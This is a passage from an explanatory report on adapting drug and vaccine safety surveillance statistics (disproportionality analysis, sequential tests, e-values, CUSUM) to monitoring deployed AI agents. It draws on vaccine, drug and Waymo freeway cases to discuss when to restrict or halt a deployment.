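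The team then varied the analysis, for example by using only American reports or only those from health professionals. When it used only reports from the first five years after a drug's approval, the analysis missed 60% of the real pairs, partly because half of all pairs had too few reports to analyse. About 60% of pairs raised an alarm in some of the seven versions but not others, so an analyst who wanted a particular answer could often have found it. But real harms typically raised an alarm in five of the seven versions and false ones in none, so agreement between versions is useful evidence.

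*Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events* (Haguinet, Painter and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test. The researchers, most of whom work for the drug company GSK, took 69 drugs approved in the United States in 2015 and 2016 and looked for harms that were later added to their labels. They counted an alarm as correct only if it came before the label changed. The standard information component detected 50.1% of the harms, and 16.1% of its alarms were correct. Among drug-harm combinations with three or fewer reports, it detected 10.9% of the harms, and 8.9% of its alarms were correct.

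In Khouri and colleagues' test, by contrast, about 86% of the standard analysis's alarms were correct. Much of the difference arises because four in ten pairs on their reference list were real, against fewer than one in ten in the GSK study. The search for unknown harms is more like the GSK study. That study may slightly understate the share of correct alarms, since a harm that no label mentioned by the end of 2019 could still be real.

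Haguinet and colleagues also tried assessing each harm using evidence about medically similar ones. For example, evidence about swelling around the eye could inform the assessment of eyelid swelling. For harms with three or fewer reports, this raised the share caught from 10.9% to 26.0% and slightly increased the share of alarms that were correct. Most harms in an early stage of an agent rollout would have that few reports, so this method could help there, but most alarms would still be false.

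### Masking, duplicates, surges and confounding

*Masking* occurs when many reports of a harm from one product raise the expected count of that harm for all the others. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a known cause of severe muscle breakdown and account for 43% of VigiBase's reports of it. As a result, the antidepressant venlafaxine did not stand out for muscle breakdown until 2010, according to *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025). With the statin reports removed, it stood out from 2003.

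The same could happen in the agent example. Suppose one badly made shopping agent without formal payment permission attracts 270 new reports of unauthorised purchases. Such purchases then rise from 1% to 9% of reports about agents without payment permission, and the ratio for agents with permission falls from 6 to 0.65, although those agents have not changed.

In 2021 almost half of the reports entering VigiBase concerned only COVID-19 vaccines. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) found that such reports cut the number of drugs flagged for headache from 387 to 221, an effect called masking. Masking may be a smaller problem in normal times. *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses* (Maignen, Hauben and colleagues, 2014) found that significant masking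 was rare in the European Union's database and mostly affected harms with few reports, though removing the strongest masking products still revealed 974 signals. Masking would probably be worse for agents than for drugs, because there are fewer agents and one popular product could supply most of the background reports.

Duplicate reports can make a few events look like a signal. VigiBase has 886 reports of lost capacity for pleasure after the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. Most arrived in 2018 and 2019, nearly all with the same seven complaints, a pattern Fusaroli and colleagues attribute to a lawsuit. Without such reports there were 67, against 97 expected. Similarly, a customer, a bank and a supplier might each report the same payment by an agent. If the 12 reports in the example described only four payments, the ratio would be 2.1 and chi-squared about 2, too low for a signal.

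Publicity can have a similar effect even when no reports are duplicated. Up to 1998, VigiBase had one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Then a fraudulent study, since retracted, claimed a link, and in 1999 there were 42 reports when 0.4 were expected.

A product can also attract more reports of a harm than expected because of who uses it. Insulin, for example, had 167 reports of stroke, against 114 expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which itself raises the risk of stroke. Among reports that mention diabetes, insulin had only 81 reports of stroke, against 166 expected. Similarly, an agent sold mainly to accountants will attract more complaints about payments than one sold to programmers, even if it handles each payment better. Analysts can compare reports from the same kind of customer, but this leaves fewer reports in each group and can introduce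 new errors. When Fusaroli and colleagues looked only at serious reports, the signal for heart failure with the cancer drug pembrolizumab disappeared, although the drug is known to damage the heart.

Because of these problems, someone has to read the reports behind a signal, and sometimes they find harms that the statistics miss. VigiBase has slightly fewer reports of sensitivity to sunlight with the asthma drug montelukast than expected, but experts identified a signal in 2009 from 16 detailed cases. In four cases the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and in two of those it returned when the patient resumed. Engineers can do a similar test on an agent by running the task on test accounts with the suspect version, then the previous one, then the suspect version again.

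### Comparing crash types without mileage

The same reasoning works for the federal reports of driverless-car crashes, which don't include mileage. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) asked whether driverless cars have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. He assembled 2,450 incidents from the federal reports and compared the 828 from 2021 to 2024 with a national sample of crashes reported to police. He used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the crashes into the government's standard types based on the companies' accounts.

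Companies must report many bumps that no driver would mention to the police, so Jang removed minor crashes before comparing driverless cars with human drivers. He did this in several ways, such as keeping only crashes with an injury, a tow or an inflated airbag, and accepted a difference only if it appeared every time. Two differences met this test. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, and the share involving a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about once for every eight times another vehicle ran into it.

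These results don't show that driverless cars crash less, because a car that had twice as many of every other kind of crash would also have a smaller share of single-vehicle ones. The finding about turning fits the large drop in intersection injuries per mile on Waymo's safety hub, but it depends more than the single-vehicle finding does on how the model sorted the crashes. The model's crash types matched the structured data in 74% of the cases Jang could check.

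The study also found ways the data could mislead. Driverless cars were towed far more often than the vehicles they collided with, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself even if the damage is slight. When every tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes appeared to make up ten times as large a share of severe crashes for driverless cars as for human drivers. That difference disappeared when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle. About 42% of the apparent gap in how often crashes caused injury arose because many driverless cars had nobody inside.

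### What AI incident data would need

Drug regulators can count harms because they code them with a shared dictionary, MedDRA, but the breadth of a term can determine whether a signal appears. For the cancer treatment tisagenlecleucel, Fusaroli and colleagues found 3 reports of "respiratory tract infection" against 2 expected, too few for a signal, but a group of related terms that included pneumonia had 109 reports against 83 expected. For the drug efalizumab, a broad category of nerve damage hid a signal for one specific kind. A dictionary of agent harms would therefore need at least two levels, such as "paid the same bill twice" within "payment error".

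A language model could assign the terms with little effort, but it may repeat the bias of whoever wrote the report. In 26 of the crashes Jang studied, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. The model recognised only 7 of these from the companies' accounts.

Reports also need to name the agent's version. Suppose an agent has 200 reports, 20 of them about version 12. Four of those 20 describe deleted files, as do 2 of the other 180. That is 20% of the reports about version 12 but only 3% of all reports, so without version labels, reviewers could easily miss the fault.

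Finding enough comparable products may be the hardest requirement to meet. If every agent deletes files equally often, none of them will stand out. Many agents also run on the same few models, so a flaw in one model could raise the number of reports both for dozens of products and for the products they are compared with. Recording the model as well as the product would let analysts compare agents built on different models.

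The comparison also needs ordinary complaints, because they make up most of the background. Gailmard and colleagues would require reports only for a short list of severe events, so ordinary complaints would have to come from the voluntary reports in their scheme. OpenAI's 19 published incidents are too few and come from a single developer. A developer with thousands of complaints could start by comparing complaints across its own versions and permissions, but it would need other companies' reports to notice a harm common to all its products.

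## Watching a known harm as use grows

Once a company knows which harm to look for, it can count cases of that harm and compare the count with the number expected at the background rate. In the earlier example, clerks misdirected one payment in 10,000, and the office-agent company raised the alarm if its agent misdirected 16 or more in 100,000. That rule is designed for a single check at the end of the stage. If the agent really makes twice as many errors as the clerks, the company would rather know after 30,000 payments than after 100,000, so its staff will want to check every week.

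### Why frequent checks raise false alarms

A test at the 5% level, run once, raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is wrong. If analysts repeat it at five evenly spaced points as the data accumulate, and stop at the first alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 14%. With ten checks it is about 19%. Ten tests on separate data would bring it to 40%, but the chance is lower here because each check reuses the data from earlier ones. It still approaches 100% if the checks continue indefinitely.

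The statistician Klim McPherson published the ten-check figure in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. He calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of the ten checks would bring the total back to 5%. He wanted researchers to fix the number and timing of the checks before they began.

### Wald's test

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that analysts can check after every event, the *sequential probability ratio test*. Suppose the agent has made enough payments that clerks would have made *m* errors on average, and the company has found *k*. If the agent is as accurate as the clerks, the Poisson probability of *k* errors is *e*^(−*m*) *m*^*k* / *k*!. If its error rate is *R* times as high, the probability is *e*^(−*Rm*) (*Rm*)^*k* / *k*!. Dividing the probability for the worse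 agent by the probability for the accurate one leaves *R*^*k* *e*^(−(*R* − 1)*m*), and the logarithm of that ratio is the score:

*k* ln *R* − (*R* − 1)*m*

With *R* = 2, the score rises by 0.69 for each error and falls by 1 for each stretch of use in which clerks would have made one error.

Wald also derived thresholds for stopping. For a false-alarm rate of α and a chance β of missing a real *R*-fold increase, the company raises the alarm when the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α and stops looking for that increase when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α). With 5% false alarms and 90% power, the thresholds are 0.90/0.05 = 18 and 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. Their logarithms, 2.89 and −2.25, are the boundaries for the score. If clerks would have made two errors, seven errors by the agent give a score of 2.85, just below the upper boundary, and eight give 3.55, which is enough to raise the alarm.

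An agent that makes no errors reaches the lower boundary after 22,500 payments. The company may then stop testing for a doubled error rate, having accepted a 10% chance of missing one, but it can't conclude that the agent is as accurate as the clerks. For example, an agent that has made 11 errors when clerks would have made ten is already below the lower boundary. If the agent's true error rate is about 1.44 times the clerks', the score doesn't tend to rise or fall, and which boundary it crosses is a matter of chance.

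Errors can come in clusters, so the company should count eight payments misdirected through one faulty supplier list as a single event, and count the clerks' errors the same way.

### A version that needs no guess

Wald's test requires the company to choose *R* beforehand, and a poor choice can lead the test to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the company sets *R* at 10 and the agent's true error rate is twice the clerks'. Each error adds 2.3 to the score, and each stretch in which clerks would have made one error subtracts 9. The agent makes two errors per stretch on average, so the score falls by about 4.4 per stretch, and the test will usually clear the agent even though it doubles the harm.

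The Vaccine Safety Datalink met this problem when it began weekly monitoring. Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2007), in *Real-Time Vaccine Safety Surveillance for the Early Detection of Adverse Events*, describe its solution, the *maximised* sequential probability ratio test, or maxSPRT. At each check, analysts use whichever *R* above 1 fits the data best, which is *k*/*m*. The score becomes

*k* ln(*k*/*m*) − (*k* − *m*)

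when *k* is greater than *m*, and 0 otherwise.

Choosing *R* after seeing the data makes high scores more likely by chance, so the boundary must be higher. The boundary also depends on how long monitoring will last, which analysts fix in advance as a number of expected harms. For a 5% false-alarm rate, *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) gives exact boundaries of 2.85 for monitoring that ends at one expected harm, 3.30 at five, 3.63 at 20 and 3.95 at 100. The table applies Wald's test with *R* = 2, and maxSPRT with a limit of 20 expected errors, to the agent's payments.

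| Errors expected from clerks | Wald: raise the alarm at | Wald: stop looking for a doubling at | maxSPRT: raise the alarm at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | not yet possible | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | not yet possible | 7 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 or fewer | 13 |
| 10 | 19 | 11 or fewer | 20 |
| 20 | 34 | 25 or fewer | 34 |

Checking continuously reduces statistical power somewhat. Over 100,000 payments, maxSPRT has a 69% chance of detecting a doubled error rate, compared with 84% for the single check at the end. But when maxSPRT detects the doubling, it takes about 41,000 payments on average. Extending the limit to 200,000 payments raises the chance to 92%. A 50% increase is harder to detect, with a 45% chance over 200,000 payments and 98% over a million.

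Kulldorff and Silva see little drawback to a longer limit for vaccines, because people are receiving the product anyway, and they care more about how quickly an alarm comes. For an agent, a longer limit may delay the next stage. They also found that waiting for at least three events before raising an alarm is usually an improvement. With a limit of 20 expected errors and no such rule, a single error in the agent's first 99 payments would trigger the alarm. The rule allows the boundary to drop from 3.63 to 3.29, which slightly raises the chance of detecting a doubling and shortens the average wait.

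The method has done fairly well on old records. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes a test using data on about eight million insured Americans. The method detected the harms of four out of five drugs with known harms and raised no alarm for two harmless comparison drugs. Lieu and colleagues tried it on records of a rotavirus vaccine that caused a rare bowel obstruction in infants. It would have raised the alarm in May 1999, about when doctors' voluntary reports were revealing the problem anyway.

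### Seizures after a combined vaccine

In September 2005 the Food and Drug Administration licensed a single-injection vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox (varicella). In the trials, 21.5% of toddlers who received it had a fever, compared with 14.9% of those given the usual two injections, according to Marin, Broder and colleagues in *Use of Combination Measles, Mumps, Rubella, and Varicella Vaccine*. Fever can cause seizures in small children, but the trials were too small to reveal an increase. Only 4,497 toddlers in them received the combined vaccine, and at the extra risk that researchers later measured, a group of that size would have about two additional seizures.

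In 2007 the Datalink began checking weekly for six possible harms in vaccinated children aged 12 to 23 months. For seizures, it compared the number in the 42 days after vaccination with the rate after the older measles, mumps and rubella vaccine from 2000 to 2006. The maxSPRT score crossed its boundary with data from about 43,000 doses given between February 2006 and August 2007 (Klein, Fireman and colleagues, 2010, *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures*).

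Investigators then found that the seizures clustered 7 to 10 days after vaccination. They compared 43,353 children who had received the combined vaccine with 314,599 who had received separate injections on the same day. During days 7 to 10, nine in 10,000 children had a febrile seizure after the combined vaccine, compared with four in 10,000 after the separate injections. According to CDC's *Recommendations from the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices*, the government's vaccine advisory committee heard these results on February 27, 2008, and dropped its preference for the combined vaccine.

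Klein and colleagues continued until they had data on 83,107 recipients of the combined vaccine. The risk of a seizure was 1.98 times as high as with separate injections, or one additional seizure for every 2,300 doses. They also compared the computer codes with medical records, and 94% of the cases they could check were real, new seizures. An analysis that used each child as their own control gave a similar result, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the finding. The manufacturer, Merck, found a ratio of 2.2 in its own study.

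Febrile seizures frighten parents but rarely cause lasting harm, so in June 2009 the committee accepted either the combined vaccine or separate injections for the first dose. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised separate injections for first doses given at 12 to 47 months of age, unless the parents preferred the combined vaccine. For second doses, the committee generally preferred the combined vaccine because neither study had found an increased risk at ages four to six.

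This advice has since become part of a wider political dispute. In September 2025 a reconstituted committee voted against giving the combined vaccine to children under four, according to Lee (2025), in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change*. ABC News (2026) reported that a federal judge suspended that vote in March 2026. The government was still contesting the judge's order on the committee's membership in October, according to Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*.

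The case is good evidence that weekly monitoring can find a harm that trials missed, but weak evidence of how many children the monitoring protected. Merck had stopped supplying the vaccine in July 2007 because of a manufacturing problem, so few children were receiving it by the time the committee acted. The Datalink might also have detected the problem sooner with a narrower window. Over 42 days the risk of a febrile seizure was only 1.5 times as high, because the four days of extra risk were averaged with weeks that had none. The office-agent company would have the same problem if its agent misdirected payments mostly in the first days after a supplier changed banks and the company averaged over the whole month.

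### Scheduled checks and checks at any time

Weekly monitoring is of little use if the data arrive once a month, as when customers reconcile their bank statements. The company can then use a *group sequential* design, which sets a small number of checks beforehand and a stricter threshold for each. Stuart Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time, about 1.6% for five checks. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming's version requires overwhelming evidence at the first check and relaxes to about 4.1% by the fifth. Pocock's is better for monitoring harm because it makes an early alarm easier. If a check may have to move, analysts can treat the 5% as a fixed total and decide how quickly to use it up over the stage. Silva and Kulldorff (2025) maintain free software that calculates the boundaries for counts of harm, even when the amount of data at each check isn't known in advance.

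*Anytime-valid* methods let analysts check whenever they like, for as long as they like. Their basic tool is the *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if nothing is wrong. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that, because of this limit on the average, an alarm set at 20 has a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 20, or 5%. An e-value is like the winnings of a gambler who stakes $1 against the claim that the agent is as accurate as the clerks, at odds that are fair if the claim is true. If the $1 grows to $20, the claim is probably false.

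Wald's ratio, before taking the logarithm, is an e-value, and the one-in-20 limit on the chance of a false alarm covers every check the company ever makes. With *R* = 2 and two errors expected, seven errors give a ratio of 17.3 and eight give 34.6. A company that doesn't know *R* can average the ratios for different values. With equal weight on *R* = 2 and *R* = 5, seven errors give an average of 21.8, which is above the alarm threshold of 20.

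A *confidence sequence* does the same for estimates. It gives a range for the error rate at every moment, with a 95% chance that all the ranges contain the true rate. These ranges must be wider than ordinary ones. After *n* tasks without an error, the rule of three puts the upper bound at 3/*n*. A confidence sequence tuned for 100,000 tasks puts it at about 3.7/*n* after 100,000 tasks and about 5.4/*n* after a million.

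For a fixed six-week stage, maxSPRT or a group sequential design will usually detect more. Anytime-valid methods are better when an agent stays in use indefinitely, or when managers can see the figures every day and will act on them whatever the plan says.

### Software releases and AI agents

Companies already use tests based on e-values to decide whether a software release can proceed, according to *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (2026). Netflix engineers, for example, have published tests for canary releases that continuously compare the new version with the old one.

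Such a comparison needs no background rate. Suppose a company sends 1% of its traffic to the new version and tracks another 1% on the old one. If the versions are equally reliable, each failure is equally likely to come from either. To bet that the new version fails twice as often, the company multiplies its e-value by 4/3 for each failure of the new version and by 2/3 for each failure of the old. After fourteen failures of the new version and three of the old, the e-value is 16.6. Another failure of the new version raises it to 22.2, which stops the release.

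Some recent research applies these methods to AI. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* treats each decision by an agent, such as a change to a company's code, as a claim to test, and tracks it with two series of e-values while the decision is in effect. Ordinary tests often fail here because an agent's next decision depends on how the last one turned out. *E-valuator* (2025) works within a single task, applying a sequential test to the scores an automated checker gives the agent's steps. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) is for auditors who choose each test case based on earlier results. The office-agent company's problem is statistically simpler than any of these because it only has to count errors and payments, and its difficulties are with the numbers it puts into the formula.

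### If the background rate is wrong

If unrecorded mistakes put the clerks' true error rate at 1.5 in 10,000 when the company assumes 1, an agent as accurate as the clerks would appear 50% worse. Over 200,000 payments, maxSPRT would raise a false alarm 45% of the time instead of 5%, and over a million payments it would almost always do so. If the clerks' true rate were 0.75 in 10,000 instead, a real doubling of the error rate would look like a 50% increase, and the chance of detecting it over 200,000 payments would fall from 92% to 45%.

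The Datalink's developers had this problem in an early pilot on old records. The newer whooping cough vaccine appeared to cause more seizures than the one it replaced, although trials had suggested the opposite. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* reports that recorded seizure rates had been rising over the years, most likely because data collection had improved.

A control group observed over the same period avoids this problem but makes rare harms slower to detect. In the Datalink's monitoring of a meningitis vaccine, an analysis with matched controls would have raised an alarm about facial paralysis after five cases among the vaccinated and none among the controls. For a rare blood disorder, the analysis with historical rates would have raised an alarm after only two cases by week 12, because historical rates predicted 0.083 cases.

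Analysts who must rely on a historical rate can allow for its uncertainty with a conditional form of maxSPRT. *Exact conditional maximized sequential probability ratio test adjusted for covariates* (2019) gives exact boundaries for this test. Analysts can also look for bias by testing outcomes the product could not have caused. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* combines a correction based on such outcomes with maxSPRT. The office-agent company could monitor the bills its customers still pay by hand. If recorded errors in those bills rise too, the customers have probably become better at noticing errors.

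### Late reports

A company may discover a misdirected payment only when the unpaid supplier complains. Suppose that always takes three weeks, and the agent makes 10,000 payments a week with twice the clerks' error rate. After four weeks, the company would expect four errors from clerks. The agent has made about eight, but suppliers have reported only the two from the first week. Wald's score is then −2.61, below the lower boundary, so the company would stop checking for a doubled error rate even though the agent's rate is twice the clerks'.

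To avoid this, the company should count only payments that are at least three weeks old, or reduce the expected number of errors to the share that would have surfaced by now. Either way it learns of the problem later, so a short stage may need a waiting period before its final decision. When an old error turns up, analysts can safely add it to the next check. But if events they already counted prove not to be errors, they need to correct the boundary, according to *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*.

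The company can also monitor a sign it sees sooner, such as payments to unfamiliar accounts. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) examines this approach for AI systems that make risk decisions, and distinguishes changes that worsen results from harmless ones. A new customer with many foreign suppliers would increase payments to unfamiliar accounts without necessarily increasing errors.

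### Many harms and many markets

The Datalink monitored six harms after the combined vaccine. Six independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the office-agent company monitors five harms in each of its nine combinations of country and permission, it runs 45 such tests, and the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 90%.

The simplest correction divides the 5% among the tests. With 45 tests, each e-value must reach 900 instead of 20. If two errors are expected and *R* = 2, the alarm then takes 13 errors instead of eight, so more people are harmed before anyone acts. The company could limit this delay by monitoring fewer harms, or by giving the most serious ones a larger share of the 5%. It could also accept some false alarms and limit the proportion of alarms that are false. With a limit of 10%, a single test needs an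 e-value of 450 to raise an alarm on its own, but if three tests reach 150, all three raise alarms.

A fault in a shared model may produce a few extra errors in every country. Suppose clerks would have made one error in each of Canada, Japan and Ireland, and the agent has made four in each. Each country's e-value is only 5.9. If the errors in the three countries are independent, the company can multiply the e-values to get 204. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) lists this ease of combination as one advantage of e-values over p-values.

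Pooling can also hide a local fault. If the agent makes nine errors in Canada, where clerks would have made ten, and nine in Japan, where they would have made one, the e-value is 188 for Japan alone but only 4.4 for the two countries combined. The company should test the countries both together and separately, and split the 5% between the two approaches, for example by setting the alarm at 40 for the pooled result and 120 for each of the three countries. The faults in both examples would still raise an alarm.

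### New versions

A long record of normal performance can hide a new fault. Suppose version 11 of the agent makes 20 errors, as many as clerks would have made, and version 12 then makes eight where clerks would have made two. The maxSPRT score is 5.09 on version 12's record alone, well above the boundary, but only 0.75 on the combined record.

The company could start a new test with every version, but each test would have a 5% risk of a false alarm. With 12 updates a year, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Short-lived versions would also produce little evidence. If clerks would make half an error on average in the time a version is in use, Wald's test with *R* = 2 would raise the alarm only after five errors by the agent.

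The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, is a method long used in factories that avoids restarting. Analysts run Wald's score continuously but set it back to zero whenever it would turn negative, so past good performance can't offset new errors. In the example, version 12's eight errors would raise the score by at least 3.55, regardless of version 11's record. A CUSUM that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, so analysts choose its boundary based on how often they can tolerate one. The company could run a CUSUM across all versions and add a separate test whenever it replaces the underlying model.

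## Deciding to restrict or halt

When the office-agent company's error count crosses its boundary, the company must decide whether to stop the agent everywhere, withdraw only its permission to pay, require a clerk to approve each payment, or carry on while engineers investigate. A needless halt deprives customers of the agent's help, but waiting too long leaves more people harmed. Companies and regulators often have to choose before they know the cause, and with fewer cases than a statistical test would need.

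### Three kinds of trigger

The most orderly way to decide when to restrict or halt a deployment is to set a statistical boundary before the stage begins, using a method such as Wald's sequential test or maxSPRT. This works only for harms that someone has chosen to count and whose background rate is roughly known, and several people may be harmed before the count crosses the boundary.

A single event can be enough to justify restricting or halting deployment if it is very serious or was expected to be extremely rare. Suppose a developer believes that its agent breaks into other organisations' computers at most once in ten million tasks, and the agent does so within its first 100,000. If the estimate were right, the chance of this would be at most 1%. The developer should doubt the estimate and the tests behind it without waiting for a second break-in.

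Events can also reveal a mechanism that is likely to produce more of them. If the agent pays a fraudster on behalf of three customers after reading the same forged invoice, the three payments count as one event in a statistical test. But engineers have learned that this version will probably pay anyone who sends such an invoice, and the fraudster could send a thousand tomorrow. That is a reason to act even if the total number of misdirected payments is still normal.

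### Weighing a needless halt against delay

Suppose an investigation will take *T* weeks. Let *p* be the chance that the agent really has a fault, *H* the weekly cost of the extra harm if it does, *C* the weekly cost of doing without the agent, and *F* the one-off cost of stopping and restarting it. Halting during the investigation is better than carrying on if

*pHT* > *CT* + *F*

Suppose the office agent makes 10,000 payments a week. Clerks would misdirect one of these, and engineers suspect that an update has a fault that would misdirect 20 more. Each error costs $1,500 on average in lost money and time, so *H* is $30,000 a week. If the company withdraws the agent's permission to pay, customers' clerks must pay the bills by hand, which costs $10,000 a week, and stopping and restarting the agent adds $5,000. For a one-week investigation, halting is better than carrying on if the chance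 of a fault is above 50%.

The company could also put the agent in approval mode. If that costs $2,500 a week in clerks' time and catches 80% of the misdirected payments, it is better than carrying on once the chance of a fault exceeds about 10%.

Wald's ratio can help estimate that chance. Suppose that before release, engineers gave the update a 5% chance of having the fault. After 1,000 payments, clerks would have made 0.1 errors on average and a faulty agent 2.1. If the agent has made one error, the odds of a fault are multiplied by 2.8, which raises the chance from 5% to 13%. Two errors would raise it to 76%. The table gives the expected cost of each choice over one week, for ordinary errors and for errors that cost ten times as much.

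| Cost of each error | Chance of a fault | Carry on | Require approval | Halt payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 13% | $3,900 | $3,280 | $15,000 |
| $1,500 | 76% | $22,800 | $7,060 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | 13% | $39,000 | $10,300 | $15,000 |
| $15,000 | 76% | $228,000 | $48,100 | $15,000 |

Approval mode is cheapest in the first three rows, and a halt is cheapest only in the last. One error in 1,000 payments is well short of Wald's boundary for an alarm, but it is enough to justify asking clerks to approve payments. A cheap restriction that the company can easily lift should have a lower threshold than a full halt.

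The figures for *p* and *H* may be badly wrong, and some harms, such as a death or a leaked medical file, are hard to price. If nobody can rule out a very large loss, that possibility may dominate *H* even when it is unlikely. The company also has an incentive to wait, because it loses revenue during a halt, while suppliers and other outsiders bear part of the harm during a delay. It should therefore agree on the costs before the stage begins, including those that fall on outsiders.

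### Waymo's freeway rides

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*. On April 11, 2026, one of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone on a Phoenix freeway, and five more did the same on April 19. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures, according to Waymo's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

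On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the root causes. The cars continued to operate on city streets.

Waymo's safety board asked for more information on June 1 and decided on a recall on June 8. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all those capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo began installing new software on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25 and had updated every car by June 29. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned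 closures and gave its remote staff more scope to help.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Nobody reported an injury in either case. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all five of its freeway markets, which also include Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

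KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the department called driverless freeway driving an "imminent hazard" because cars had kept entering construction zones despite the restrictions and fixes that followed May 18. Waymo's cars had made 16 reported entries since April, but many happened at the same place or on the same night, so there may have been as few as four separate occasions. Four events are too few for a statistical test to show much, especially since outsiders lack the freeway mileage to calculate a rate. But a car that drives at speed towards road workers could kill several of them, and the mechanism was clear enough to expect more entries.

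California's order applies only within the state (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said it restricted its other markets to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). A wider pause made sense on technical grounds because Waymo's cars run much the same software everywhere, and closures in Texas use much the same cones and signs as those in California. The fault therefore depended on the type of road, not the state. A company that paused only where a regulator ordered it to would leave the same risk in place elsewhere.

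The case for keeping city streets open was also fairly strong. Cars travel more slowly there, the recalled fault concerned freeway construction, and Waymo's good injury record comes from streets other than freeways. The cars could still make most trips by slower routes, so the freeway halt disrupted service only modestly. This reasoning applies less well to the Interstate 280 incident, because police also direct traffic on city streets, and a car that misunderstands them on a freeway might also misunderstand them there.

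Waymo thus twice responded to freeway incursions and returned to service, and both times more incursions followed. Illegal passes of school buses likewise continued after that recall. Each fix may still have reduced the rate of incursions, but nobody outside the company can tell without knowing how many closures the cars encountered before and after it.

### Two vaccines and a gene therapy

Medicines regulators have had to act on similarly limited evidence. In each case below, they acted before anyone had a precise estimate of the risk.

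| Product | Cases when action came | Exposure | Days from approval to action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaShield, 1999 | 15 reported bowel obstructions | About 1.5 million doses | 319 | Withdrawn after three months |
| Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine, 2021 | 6 cases of rare blood clots, one fatal | More than 6.8 million doses | 45 | Resumed after 10 days with a warning |
| Elevidys, for patients unable to walk, 2025 | 2 deaths from liver failure | More than 800 patients, most of them able to walk | 360 | Approval for this group removed |

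RotaShield was an oral vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. By early July 1999, VAERS had received 15 reports of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, and 12 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose. Among all the infants vaccinated, chance would have produced 14 to 16 cases in the week after a dose, so the count alone was unremarkable. But doctors report only some cases, 13 of the 15 had followed the first dose, and early studies in California and Minnesota also suggested a risk.

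On July 16 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended postponing the vaccine until November. The rotavirus season was still months away in most of the United States, so a needless halt would have done little harm. Larger studies then confirmed a risk of roughly one additional case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

A halt that is right for one market can do harm when others copy it. In poorer countries, rotavirus was killing several hundred thousand children a year. The vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths there than it caused, but governments were reluctant to use a product that the United States had abandoned. The next rotavirus vaccines did not become widely available until 2006, after trials with more than 60,000 infants each.

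The clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine came with low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. Six cases in 6.8 million doses is fewer than one in a million, but the combination is extremely rare otherwise. European regulators had also seen it after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar modified virus, so a shared mechanism seemed likely. Doctors needed a warning quickly because heparin, a usual treatment for clots, might make this condition worse. The pause disrupted vaccination relatively little because two other vaccines supplied more than 95% of American doses.

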